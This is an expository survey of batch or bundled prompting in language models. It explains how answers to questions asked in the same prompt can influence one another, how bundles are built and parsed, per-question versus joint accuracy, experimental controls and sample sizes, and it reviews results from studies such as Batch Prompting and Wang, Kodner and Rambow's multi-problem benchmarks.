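# Bundling several independent tasks into one language model prompt

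## What it means to put several tasks in one prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it. Most prompts contain one question, but a prompt can contain ten. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) gives an example with two school problems. One is to find how much money Ali has if he starts with $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The other is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white. A user can send each problem in its own prompt and get two replies, 71 and 3, or send one prompt that lists the problems as Q[1] and Q[2] and get one reply with the answers labelled A[1] and A[2].

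The two problems are unrelated, and the correct answers are 71 and 3 whether they are asked together or separately. Findings on whether a model also gives the same answers either way differ by model, kind of task and number of questions.

A *bundle* is a single prompt that contains several tasks or questions, each needing its own answer. The *bundle size*, b, is the number of questions in the bundle (also called the batch size, composition size or instance count). Researchers compare bundles against a baseline of *separate prompting*, which uses one prompt per question.

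### Tokens, context and reasoning

A language model works on tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines a token as a unit that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a fragment of a few bytes. The *context* is the sequence of tokens available to the model when it produces the next one. It includes instructions, questions, any documents, and whatever the model has already written in its reply. The *context window* is the maximum length of this sequence. All the questions in a bundle and their answers must fit inside one window.

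Prompts often contain worked examples, which are sample questions with their answers, placed before the real questions. A prompt with worked examples is called *few-shot*, and one without them is called *zero-shot*. Cheng and his co-authors put twelve worked examples before their test questions, while Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, used one. The original argument for bundling was that it avoids the waste of resending the examples with every question, since twelve solved problems take up far more text than one new problem.

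In *chain-of-thought*, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. For Ali's money, it would first write that half of 100 is 50, then that 21 and 50 make 71. In 2023, people usually got a model to do this by putting worked examples with such steps in the prompt. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of steps before they answer, whether or not the prompt contains an example. *Reasoning tokens* are the tokens in those steps.

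A model can write many tokens for each task. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) measured the average output per question, including the answer, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with one question per prompt. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small open model, wrote 7,663 tokens, and Claude Opus 5 at medium effort wrote 689. At Qwen's rate, twenty questions would take about 153,000 tokens. The open models in the study had context limits of at least 131,072 tokens, and the researchers left out bundles of twenty GPQA-Diamond questions because those bundles overflowed the context.

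### Why the answers can affect one another

A language model first processes the whole prompt, in a stage called *prefill*, and then writes its reply, in a stage called *decoding*. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, adding each to the context before computing probabilities for the next. In both stages, the model's computation at each token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones.

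Write I for the instruction, Q for a question and A for an answer. With separate prompting, the model draws answer i from

$$P(A_i \mid I, Q_i).$$

With a bundle of b questions, in which all the questions come first and the answers follow in order, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_b \mid I, Q_1,\dots,Q_b)=\prod_{i=1}^{b} P(A_i \mid I, Q_1,\dots,Q_b,\,A_1,\dots,A_{i-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, applied in the order the model writes the answers. Unlike in separate prompting, each answer is also conditioned on the other questions and any answers already written. When the model calculates the number of bolts, Ali's problem and the figure of $71 are both in the context.

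Two questions are independent in the world if the answer to one carries no information about the answer to the other. For such questions, an ideal system would give answer i the same probability in the bundle as it would alone. Nothing in how these models work guarantees this. The number 71, the length and style of the first answer, or a mistake in it can all shift the probabilities of later tokens. *Leakage* is any effect of one question, or of its answer, on the answer to another question in the bundle. The formula shows only that leakage is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how large it is and whether it helps or hurts.

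A question's position in the prompt affects how much the other questions and answers can influence it. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for models that answer several questions about one picture. The model's internal representation of the first question cannot depend on the others, because they come later. But the model writes the first answer after reading every question, so it can draw on all of them. Being first therefore protects a question from the others during prefill but not during decoding. The last question is protected at neither stage, and its answer can also be influenced by all the other answers, which come before it.

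Some researchers want this dependence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, use language models to predict how a survey respondent would answer questions the respondent was never asked. Correctly predicting how important religion is to someone may help the model predict their view of same-sex marriage, but it can't use the first prediction if each question has a separate prompt. They note that later answers can draw on earlier ones "but not vice versa", so they care about the order of the questions.

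For reasoning models this one-way rule needs a qualification. The reasoning tokens come before the first answer, and in a bundle they deal with many questions. If R stands for the whole chain of reasoning, the model draws its first answer from

$$P(A_1 \mid I, Q_1,\dots,Q_b, R),$$

and R may already contain the working for question ten. The model still generates strictly from left to right, but a later question can now affect an earlier answer through its worked solution as well as through its wording.

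### Practices that are easy to confuse with bundling

The word "batch" causes most of the confusion, because engineers used it for something else long before anyone wrote about batch prompting. A company that runs a language model receives prompts from many users at once, and its servers process them in parallel on the same chips. *CoRun* (2026) describes how modern servers add new requests to the group and remove finished ones between steps of the model, to keep the hardware busy. Each prompt in the group keeps its own context. If Ali's problem and the robe problem arrived as separate prompts, the model would compute each answer from its own question alone, even if it processed both on the same chip at the same time.

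Parallel processing can nevertheless change an answer slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the effect to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The number of prompts in a group can alter the order in which the chip adds, and that number depends on how busy the server is. No information passes from one user's prompt to another's, but the rounding difference can change which token the model chooses. A single answer that differs between a separate prompt and a bundle is therefore weak evidence of leakage, since the separate prompt might have produced a different answer on a second try. Repeated runs help. The study of fragile tasks, for instance, bases most of its accuracy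 estimates on five independent trials.

Providers also sell discounted batch services. A customer of OpenAI's *Batch API* uploads a file of up to 50,000 requests, one per line, and gets the results within 24 hours at half the usual price. In *Batch processing*, Anthropic describes a similar half-price service for up to 100,000 requests and promises to process them independently, with "no data leakage between requests". Results can come back out of order, so the customer gives each request an identifier. For accuracy, this is equivalent to sending each prompt separately and waiting longer for the results. A customer could also use a batch service with bundling, by putting several tasks in each request.

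Giving a model tasks one at a time in a conversation is more similar to bundling them in one prompt. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, has three modes. "Single-item" starts a new context for every question, "sequential" asks the questions one after another in the same conversation, and "battery" puts them all in one prompt. In the sequential mode, the model answers each question before it receives the next, so later questions cannot influence earlier answers.

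| Arrangement | In the context when the model begins answer i |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts | The instruction and question i |
| Separate prompts, grouped on a server or in a discounted batch | The instruction and question i |
| One conversation, one question at a time | The instruction, questions 1 to i, answers 1 to i−1 |
| Bundle | The instruction, all b questions, answers 1 to i−1 |

A prompt with many constraints also differs from a bundle because its requirements all apply to the same piece of text. Suppose a user wants a product description in French, under a hundred words, without adjectives, ending in a question. The model has to satisfy all four requirements together. The length limit makes the others harder to meet, and removing it changes what counts as a good description. Bundled tasks are independent, so removing the robe problem doesn't change the correct answer to Ali's.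 A grader can also mark each answer in a bundled reply separately, as the fragility study does. That study cites research on following several instructions at once as a separate case, because combining tasks there also changes their structure and the number of tokens they need. Evidence that models miss more constraints as the list grows therefore does not apply directly to bundles.

Independence is partly a matter of degree. The benchmark of Son and colleagues contains 13 combined tasks whose steps build on one another and 12 whose parts do not. To check this sorting, they had GPT-3.5 solve 200 examples of each combination and tested whether success on one part was associated with success on another. It was in both groups, but the association was much stronger where the steps build on one another (an odds ratio of 8.44, compared with 2.64). The parts in the second group are still related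 in context, so perhaps a difficult passage makes every question about it harder. The tasks about Ali and the robe are more independent of each other than those in many of the bundles in the literature.

### Who bundles, and why

Ordinary users put several tasks in one prompt when they paste in a problem set or a list of requests. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) describe a non-expert who pastes in a pile of film reviews and wants to know how many are positive. This person could split the reviews into separate prompts or write code to do so, but the researchers consider that often impractical for someone without the skills. They also point to automated data analysis as a source of demand. A database query that applies a language model to every row of a table similarly pairs one instruction with thousands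 of short inputs.

People who label data with a language model can put every question about a text into one prompt or use a separate prompt for each. There is a similar reason to bundle when extracting the fields of a form, because the picture of the form is the same for every field. In survey simulation, the repeated material is much longer than the question. *SCBO* calculates that for the World Values Survey, the shared context averages 491 tokens per prediction and the question 71, across 25 million pairs of respondent and question.

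Test designers bundle questions either to save time or to make a test harder. To save time, *UNICBench* (2026), a test of counting ability, gives the model all the questions about a document together and tells it to answer every one in order. Harder tests are useful because models now score so high on many benchmarks that the scores barely separate them, and asking several questions at once may reveal weaknesses that single questions do not. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools multiple-choice questions and has the model assign an option to each. Under its scoring rule, an option can be correct for at most one question, so choosing it twice counts as two errors. This rule deliberately makes the questions dependent on each other, so the test is a poor measure of how bundling alone affects accuracy.

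### The main lines of research

*Batch prompting*, introduced in the 2023 paper of that name, means putting several questions from the same task under one shared instruction or one shared set of worked examples. *Multi-task inference*, from a 2024 paper by Son and co-authors, means putting different tasks in one prompt, each with its own instruction. In 2024 and 2025, other groups built tests with several problems in each prompt, covering classification, reasoning and mixtures of tasks, to see how much a model can handle at once.

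In 2026, Chen and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 2 to 2,000. A second study by the same team, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), kept the inputs the same and changed only their order. Both studies are only partly about bundling, because their main task calls for one overall answer, such as a count or the most frequent label. The model can judge every input correctly and still combine the judgements wrongly. The first study also includes a version that does bundle tasks, in which the model has to write down its judgement of each input as well as the overall answer.

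## How a bundled prompt is built and scored

To bundle questions, a program writes them into one prompt, sends it, and splits the reply into separate answers. Errors can occur at every stage, and some lower the model's score even though they have nothing to do with its ability to answer the questions.

### Writing the prompt

A bundle with the problems about Ali and the robe could look like this:

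```
Solve each problem. Give only the number, without working.

1. Ali has $21 and gets half of Leila's $100. How much has he now?
2. A robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white.
   How many bolts is that?

End with one line per problem, in the same order, starting with
the problem's number.
```

The first line is the shared instruction. Its wording should change as little as possible in a comparison with separate prompts, because new wording, like the extra questions, may affect the model's answers. In their study of fragile tasks, Li and colleagues change "questions" to "question" in the opening sentence when there is only one. The prompts in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of automatic marking, differ more. The bundled version tells the model to grade each student's answer independently and to keep the item numbers, which the single-question version does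 not. Both additions are sensible, but they could cause a difference in scores.

Each question needs a label. Cheng and his co-authors label a question "Q[3]" and its answer options "Answer Choices[3]". *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024) lists questions as "Q1:", "Q2:" and so on under the heading "Questions", followed by the heading "Answers". A question that contains its own numbered list can look like several questions. Li and colleagues make the boundaries clear by putting each question on a single line.

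If the prompt includes worked examples, they should follow the same layout as the bundle. Cheng and colleagues divide K examples into K/b groups, each with b questions followed by b answers. They chose twelve examples because twelve divides evenly by 2, 3, 4 and 6. This keeps the content of the examples constant, but the prompt contains fewer demonstrations of the complete pattern as bundles grow, from six when b is 2 to two when b is 6. Some of the accuracy lost in larger bundles could therefore come from having fewer demonstrations.

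The last part of the prompt sets the output format. Li and colleagues ask for a block headed "Answer:" with exactly one numbered line per question, and tell the model to re-read the block and check the count. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, a test that bundles maths, science and programming problems, ask for each maths or science answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command for framing text. They avoided JSON, a strict data format that programs can read directly, because earlier studies indicated that strict format requirements reduce performance. Chen and colleagues, in their study of up to 2,000 inputs, use JSON with one entry per input, such as `{"1": 1, "2": 0, "3": 1}` for three film reviews. The model writes its explanation after these labels, so the explanation can't help it choose them.

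| Format | What links an answer to its question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered lines (Li and colleagues) | The line number | A line is missing, or one answer runs over two lines |
| Tags such as A[2] (Cheng and colleagues) | The number in the tag | The model repeats or skips a tag |
| Boxed answers (Pan and colleagues) | The order of the boxes | A skipped question or an extra box shifts every later answer |
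| JSON (Chen and colleagues) | The key for each question | One stray character can make the whole reply unreadable |

Some prompts, such as the one in *UNICBench*, tell the model to give exactly the required number of answers. Such an instruction was often not enough for older models. In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave several models five sentences at a time and asked whether each was grammatical. GPT-3.5 returned five answers on average, while FLAN-T5-XL returned one. FLAN-T5-XL was right 80.2% of the time on single sentences, so it could evidently judge grammar. A low score on its bundles would have reflected the missing answers instead, and the researchers did not calculate one.

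### Splitting the reply into answers

A *parser* is a program that extracts answers from a model's reply. When a prompt contains one question, the parser has to find only the final answer. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the last valid boxed answer, so it ignores earlier guesses in the reasoning. On a bundle, this rule would return only the answer to the last question.

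A parser for bundles has to collect every answer, so it can no longer treat earlier boxes as drafts. Suppose a model skips question two of five and boxes correct answers to the rest. A parser that matches boxes by order will file the answer to question three under question two, and shift each later answer in the same way. The model may then score one out of five despite answering four questions correctly. Numbered formats make these *misfiled answers* easier to avoid, but the parser must also read the numbers correctly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with human ones, describes a rule that matches whole numbers so that the parser does not read "10" as "1". In a bundle of ten or more questions, that error could affect the question numbers as well as the answers.

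Another option is to have a second language model extract the answers. Pan and colleagues compared this with fixed rules. They told the extracting model not to solve anything itself and to write "None" for a question without an answer. They tested several models, including a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. On bundles from MATH500, a set of competition problems, that model's accuracy was 88.97% with fixed rules and 92.18% with the extracting model. Its accuracy on separate prompts was 94.60%, which is 5.6 points above the first score and 2.4 above the second. The separate-prompt score might also have risen with the extracting model, so the exact share of the loss from bundling that was due to parsing is unclear.

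Pan and colleagues kept the fixed rules because they are cheaper and more stable. They also examined four models' errors on another set of problems, found no violations of the required format, and concluded that the losses came mainly from the models themselves. That is probably right for the large losses in their study, but the choice of parser matters when the loss is only two or three points.

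Checking a sample by hand gives some idea of a parser's reliability. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a check of 500 replies. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. The failures included replies with contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. Each of these replies answered a single question. In a bundled reply, the parser has to find more answers and has more ways to mix them up, so parsing bundled replies needs a separate check.

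Researchers can also ask the model again when a reply is invalid, and Chen and colleagues allow up to three retries. This keeps small formatting errors from counting against the model, but it also makes their rate of invalid replies lower than the rate a user would see on the first try.

### Per-question and joint accuracy

Suppose a test has M bundles of b questions each. Let Â stand for the answer that the parser finds and A for the correct answer, with m marking the bundle and i the question. *Per-question accuracy* is the share of all questions with a correct answer:

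$$\text{per-question accuracy}=\frac{1}{Mb}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta(\hat A_{m,i},A_{m,i}),$$

where δ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use this measure. *Joint accuracy* is the share of bundles in which every answer is correct:

$$\text{joint accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{b}\delta(\hat A_{m,i},A_{m,i}).$$

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, its joint accuracy on b questions, meaning the chance that it gets them all right, is p to the power b. At 98% per question, it gets all ten questions right 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and all fifty right 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). One error in fifty would hardly matter to someone sorting film reviews, but if every field of a fifty-field form has to be right, most forms would contain a mistake. To complete 90%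 of such forms without error, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per field.

But errors may not be independent, and per-question accuracy is then a much weaker guide to joint accuracy. At 98% per-question accuracy, bundles of fifty questions average one error each. Joint accuracy is 0% if every bundle contains exactly one error, but 98% if all the errors fall in 2% of the bundles.

The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model X answers 98% of questions correctly, with independent errors, while model Y answers every question correctly in 95% of its replies and produces nonsense in the rest. X has higher per-question accuracy, 98% to 95%, but with fifty questions per prompt Y has higher joint accuracy, 95% to 36%. Real models also differ in how their errors are spread across replies. In the study by Chen and colleagues, replies with at least one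 wrong label averaged 117 wrong labels for Grok 4 Fast and 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although these averages combine bundles of very different sizes.

Joint accuracy falls as bundles grow, even if bundling does no harm. To find the effect of bundling, one has to group the answers from separate prompts into the same sets and calculate their joint accuracy too. If sets of ten separate answers are all correct 82% of the time, and bundles of ten are too, bundling has not reduced joint accuracy.

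Chen and colleagues' main score, which they call the success rate, covers only the overall answer, so two errors can cancel out. If the model mistakes one positive review for negative and one negative review for positive, its count of positive reviews is still correct.

### Replies without a usable answer

The *invalid rate* is the share of replies, or of questions, for which the parser finds no usable answer. The choice matters because a single unreadable reply or time-out on a bundle of fifty questions loses all fifty answers.

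Researchers also disagree about whether to count invalid answers as wrong. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes them from its accuracy score, and it excludes any group of questions with an invalid answer from one of its other measures. *TIPS* (2026), a study of how models recognise ambiguous questions, counts invalid answers as errors and reports the share of valid answers separately. *When Synthetic Users Fail* excludes invalid answers from its main scores but also reports results that count them all as failures, since they may not occur at random.

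Missing answers in a bundle are unlikely to be random. A model that runs out of output space leaves the last questions unanswered, and a model may be more likely to skip a hard question than an easy one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and omits 10. Its accuracy is 80% if omissions count as errors and 89% if they are excluded. If its accuracy with separate prompts is 85%, bundling appears harmful by the first calculation and helpful by the second. The first calculation is the better main score because a user who wanted 100 answers has 80 correct ones either way. It is still useful to list the causes of failure separately, and Pan and colleagues distinguish truncated output, endless repetition, wrong format, skipped questions, answers lost between the reasoning and the final summary, and errors in the reasoning itself.

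### Controls for a fair comparison

If a model tends to do worse on later questions, a question's score depends on where it happens to stand. Pan and colleagues deal with this by rotation. For a test of N questions, they build N prompts:

$$p_i=\text{Compose}(q_i,\,q_{i+1},\,\dots,\,q_{i+b-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where the list starts again from the first question after the last one. With five questions and b = 3, the prompts contain questions 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2. Question 3 comes last, then in the middle, then first. Every question appears exactly once in every position, at the price of b times as many prompts as plain bundling would need.

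Rotation changes a question's position but keeps it with mostly the same questions. For example, question 3 follows question 2 in every prompt except the one that starts with question 3. If a benchmark lists its questions by topic or difficulty, each bundle will contain similar questions, and the results may not hold for bundles of randomly chosen questions. Shuffling the list before building the prompts avoids this.

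Comparing bundle sizes raises a similar issue, because a larger bundle may happen to contain harder problems. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 100 classification problems and used the first 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of each set, so each larger bundle contained everything in the smaller ones. The added problems may still differ in difficulty, so scoring only the shared problems at both sizes would be even cleaner.

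Another control is to use only questions that a model can answer correctly when asked separately, so that failures in the bundle do not simply reflect hard or badly labelled questions. Chen and colleagues tested nine of the sixteen models in their main study on one input at a time, using 2,500 inputs for most tasks, and kept the inputs that all nine got right. They dropped three tasks on which too few inputs passed, including detecting swapped words in a sentence, where all nine models were right on only 69.3% of inputs. They assumed that the other seven models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would do about as well.

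A model can still fail a question that passed filtering. If it answers a question correctly nine times in ten, the question will usually pass a single trial and then fail one repeat in ten, even in a separate prompt. This matters most for very large bundles. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on the filtered inputs would average two errors in 2,000 and get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time. Some of the decline at such sizes would therefore occur even if bundling had no effect. Researchers can correct for this by running the separate prompts again after filtering and using those results as the baseline. Filtering also leaves only easy questions, so the findings may not apply to hard ones.

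An equal output limit can apply to each reply or to each question. Pan and colleagues gave reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per reply, whether the prompt contained one question or several. A bundle of five therefore had an average of 6,400 tokens per question, whereas the same limit per question would have allowed 160,000 for the bundle. Testing with a limit per reply measures how well bundling works for a user who has that limit, but it confounds interference between questions with a lack of space. To separate these, Pan and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens for two models. The bundled scores on five maths benchmarks changed by less than one point, so space was evidently not the main problem for those two models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the limit was 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten per input in a bundle of 2,000, so some of their unreadable replies at that size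 may have been cut off.

Finally, researchers should choose the bundle size before they see the test scores. In the 2023 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the main table reports the best of four bundle sizes for each of ten datasets, and on average those scores are about 1 point below separate prompting. The appendix reports scores for every size. When one size is used for all datasets, the average loss is 2.3 points for bundles of two, 2.6 for three, 3.5 for four and 6.1 for six. Some datasets may suit a particular size. But even if all four sizes were equally good, the highest of four independent noisy scores would on average exceed the true accuracy by about one standard error, which is 2.5 points for 300 questions at 75% accuracy. The excess is smaller when all four runs use the same questions, as they did here. To avoid this bias, a user can tune the bundle size on one set of questions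 and measure accuracy on another.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would give a different score. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 school maths problems and found an accuracy of 96% with separate prompts and 93% with bundles. The 95% margin of error on the 96% score is plus or minus 3.8 points. If the two scores had come from independent samples, the 95% interval for their difference would be 3 points plus or minus 6.3, which includes zero. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from chance would then take about 440 questions per condition.

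Asking the same questions alone and in bundles gives a more precise comparison, because it removes differences in difficulty between the two samples. The result then depends on how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly alone and 930 in bundles. If 35 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the confidence interval for the 3-point loss would be plus or minus 1.2 points. With different questions in each condition, it would be plus or minus 2.0 points.

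Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable. GPT-4's score could drop from 96 to 93 with as few as three changed answers, all from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

These intervals assume that answers are independent, but answers in the same reply can be wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two answers in a bundle of b questions, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With b = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so 1,000 bundled questions give about as much information as 170 independent ones. It is safer to calculate the interval using the bundle as the unit.

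Pan and colleagues ran their smallest benchmarks eight times, which averages out the randomness in the model's replies but adds no new questions. Rotation likewise produces b answers to each question without adding questions. Chen and colleagues drew five random sets of inputs for each task and bundle size, so the success rate for one model on one task at one size can only be a multiple of 20%. Their averages over many tasks or models are much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

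## Short questions of the same kind

Bundling works best for short questions that share one instruction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each answer is a word or a number, and dozens of questions fit easily into the context. Researchers have tested this case more than any other, and the losses in accuracy are usually small. The exceptions depend on the length of the inputs, the form of the answer and the model.

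### Codex and the first chat models

Cheng and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2023 on Codex, an OpenAI model derived from GPT-3 and trained further on program code. They used ten datasets of everyday knowledge, arithmetic and sentence classification, with twelve worked examples in every prompt. In their main table, bundling raised accuracy on four datasets and lowered it on six. The changes run from +3.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to −4.0 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. These are differences of nine questions out of 300 and ten out of 254. The main table gives only the best bundle size for each dataset, and the results for every size are less even:

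| Dataset (accuracy of Codex, %) | Separate | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 65.3 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.7 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 55.0 | 49.7 |
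| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 46.1 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 86.6 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 68.1 |

The full results give little support to Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that AQuA lost the most in the main table because it was the hardest dataset for Codex. Averaged over the four sizes, AddSub lost 8.1 points and AQuA 7.6, although Codex solved 86.6% of the AddSub problems when it got them one at a time. GSM8K, the third hardest dataset, lost only 0.9 points on average. The worked examples can't explain the pattern either, since AddSub and MultiArith had the same ones and MultiArith lost almost nothing.

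The evidence on input length is better, because the researchers changed the length and kept the questions the same. They used WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, and had Codex write a small program to answer each one. The input for each table was either the column names alone (24 tokens on average), a fuller description of the columns (58 tokens), or that description plus three rows of the table (216 tokens).

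| What Codex saw of each table | Separate | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | 45.7 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Fuller description | 54.3 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Description and three rows | 60.3 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 38.0 |

The three rows clearly helped when each question had its own prompt, but in bundles of six, Codex did worse with the rows than with the column names alone. The loss from bundling six questions was 4.4 points for the shortest inputs and 22.3 for the longest. Length may not be the only cause, because six tables with rows also contain more names and numbers that a model can attach to the wrong question.

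The same team tried three later OpenAI models on five of the datasets. GPT-3.5 did better with bundles on four of them, gaining 2.3 points on average and 5.7 on GSM8K. GPT-4 lost 1.2 points on average, and the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3 lost 1.5. Cheng and colleagues conclude that chat models tend to gain from bundling, and credit the *system message*, a separate field for standing instructions. Only the GPT-3.5 results fit this conclusion, because GPT-4 also accepts a system message but improved on one dataset, stayed level on one and got worse on three. With only 100 questions per dataset, net changes of two or three answers could easily be due to chance.

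The losses stayed small even without chain-of-thought. When Codex gave only its answers, bundling lowered its scores by 1.1 to 4.0 points on four datasets, again at a favourable bundle size.

### Labelling without worked examples

A user who pastes in a list of reviews rarely adds twelve worked examples. In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) tested bundles without worked examples. They used seven models: Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and an April 2024 version of GPT-4. All are now old, so the exact figures are out of date.

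In the six benchmarks, the model must determine the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), the topic of a news item (AGNews), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), how one sentence relates logically to another (SNLI), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC). Bundles contained 5 to 100 single texts or 3 to 50 pairs, with 100 different bundles at each size.

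Across all models, benchmarks and sizes, accuracy averaged 75.5% with separate prompts and 72.3% with bundles, and it generally declined as bundles grew. Wang and colleagues also found that models kept at least 90% of their separate-prompt accuracy in about 76% of cases. This threshold is lenient, since a model that scores 90% on single texts would meet it with 81% on bundles. GPT-4 met it every time and GPT-3.5 only 57% of the time, so the small average loss hides large differences between models.

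Wang, Kodner and Rambow extended their work in a second paper, *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2025), which describes a benchmark of 53,100 bundled prompts that adds twelve reasoning datasets to the six for classification. They report that nearly all the models did better on SNLI in bundles than alone, at every bundle size from 3 to 50. For each of 180 combinations of model, benchmark and bundle size, they also tested whether errors fell on the same labels in bundles as in separate prompts. The difference was statistically significant in nine combinations, the number expected by chance at their 5% threshold. Bundling therefore seems to have added a few errors of the usual kind without pushing the models towards a particular label. They also found no clear effect of a task's position in the bundle.

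In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B on the reasoning datasets, which include simple arithmetic. Each prompt contained 2, 5 or 10 problems from one dataset, with 300 prompts per size. Both models did roughly as well as with separate prompts, and sometimes better, though accuracy again tended to fall as the number of problems grew. GPT-3.5 generally did better when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", as it does with single problems. These results look better than they were because the researchers left out any result with fewer than 50 readable outputs. This removed GPT-3.5's results for prompts with more than two questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, even though those prompts would have failed for a user.

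Tests of six more models, for a total of thirteen, helped show where the ability comes from. Developers usually give a model *instruction tuning*, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Llama-3 8B with instruction tuning correctly judged the grammar of 80.5% of sentences given singly and 79.4% of those in bundles of five. The version without it fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. The largest GPT-3 model also had no instruction tuning, but its accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.4%. A GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters gave almost no answers to bundles. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a great deal but may not be necessary.

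### Asking for lists instead of labels

Suppose a prompt contains five film reviews, and reviews 1, 3 and 4 are positive. A user can ask for one label per review, in order, or for the numbers of the positive reviews, in which case the correct reply is "1, 3, 4". Both replies contain the same information, but the models in these studies were much worse at listing the numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the list task. In *SelectAll*, the model gets one prompt and lists the numbers of the texts in each class. In *SelectOne*, it gets a separate prompt for each class, for example one to list the positive reviews and another to list the negative reviews from the same set. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower on SelectAll than on bundled labelling, and 32.0 points lower on SelectOne. The gap appeared even with three or five texts. It also appeared on 1,000 new text pairs that the researchers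 made, so memorised test data can't explain it.

To test whether the models could not handle lists of numbers, the researchers replaced each news item with its correct topic and asked for the numbers again. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then scored close to 100%. The models could classify, and the better ones could list numbers, but they did badly when they had to do both at once. Wang and colleagues infer that language models "lack true understanding of the problems presented in different forms". They add that this may not be human-like, because people should be able to sort three or five short texts equally well either way. They present this claim about people as a plausible assumption, not an experimental result.

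A simpler reading is that writing the list is a different and harder task. When a model writes labels in order, it makes one decision at a time and writes each one down. To write "1, 3", it also has to judge review 2, but the only sign of that judgement is the missing number. Letting the model write the labels before the list would help distinguish the two readings. This should close most of the gap if the difficulty lies in making several judgements without writing them down, but help little if the models lack understanding.

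Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on bundles of ten. They added a worked example that puts the labels before the lists. The table shows the average accuracy over all six benchmarks.

| Model | Labels only | SelectAll | SelectAll, labels first | SelectOne | SelectOne, labels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 66.3 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.4 | 72.9 | 79.2 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
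| GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.4 | 65.1 | 58.4 | 47.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 73.3 | 62.4 | 59.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 38.3 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 68.7 | 53.2 | 57.6 | 23.0 | 25.8 |

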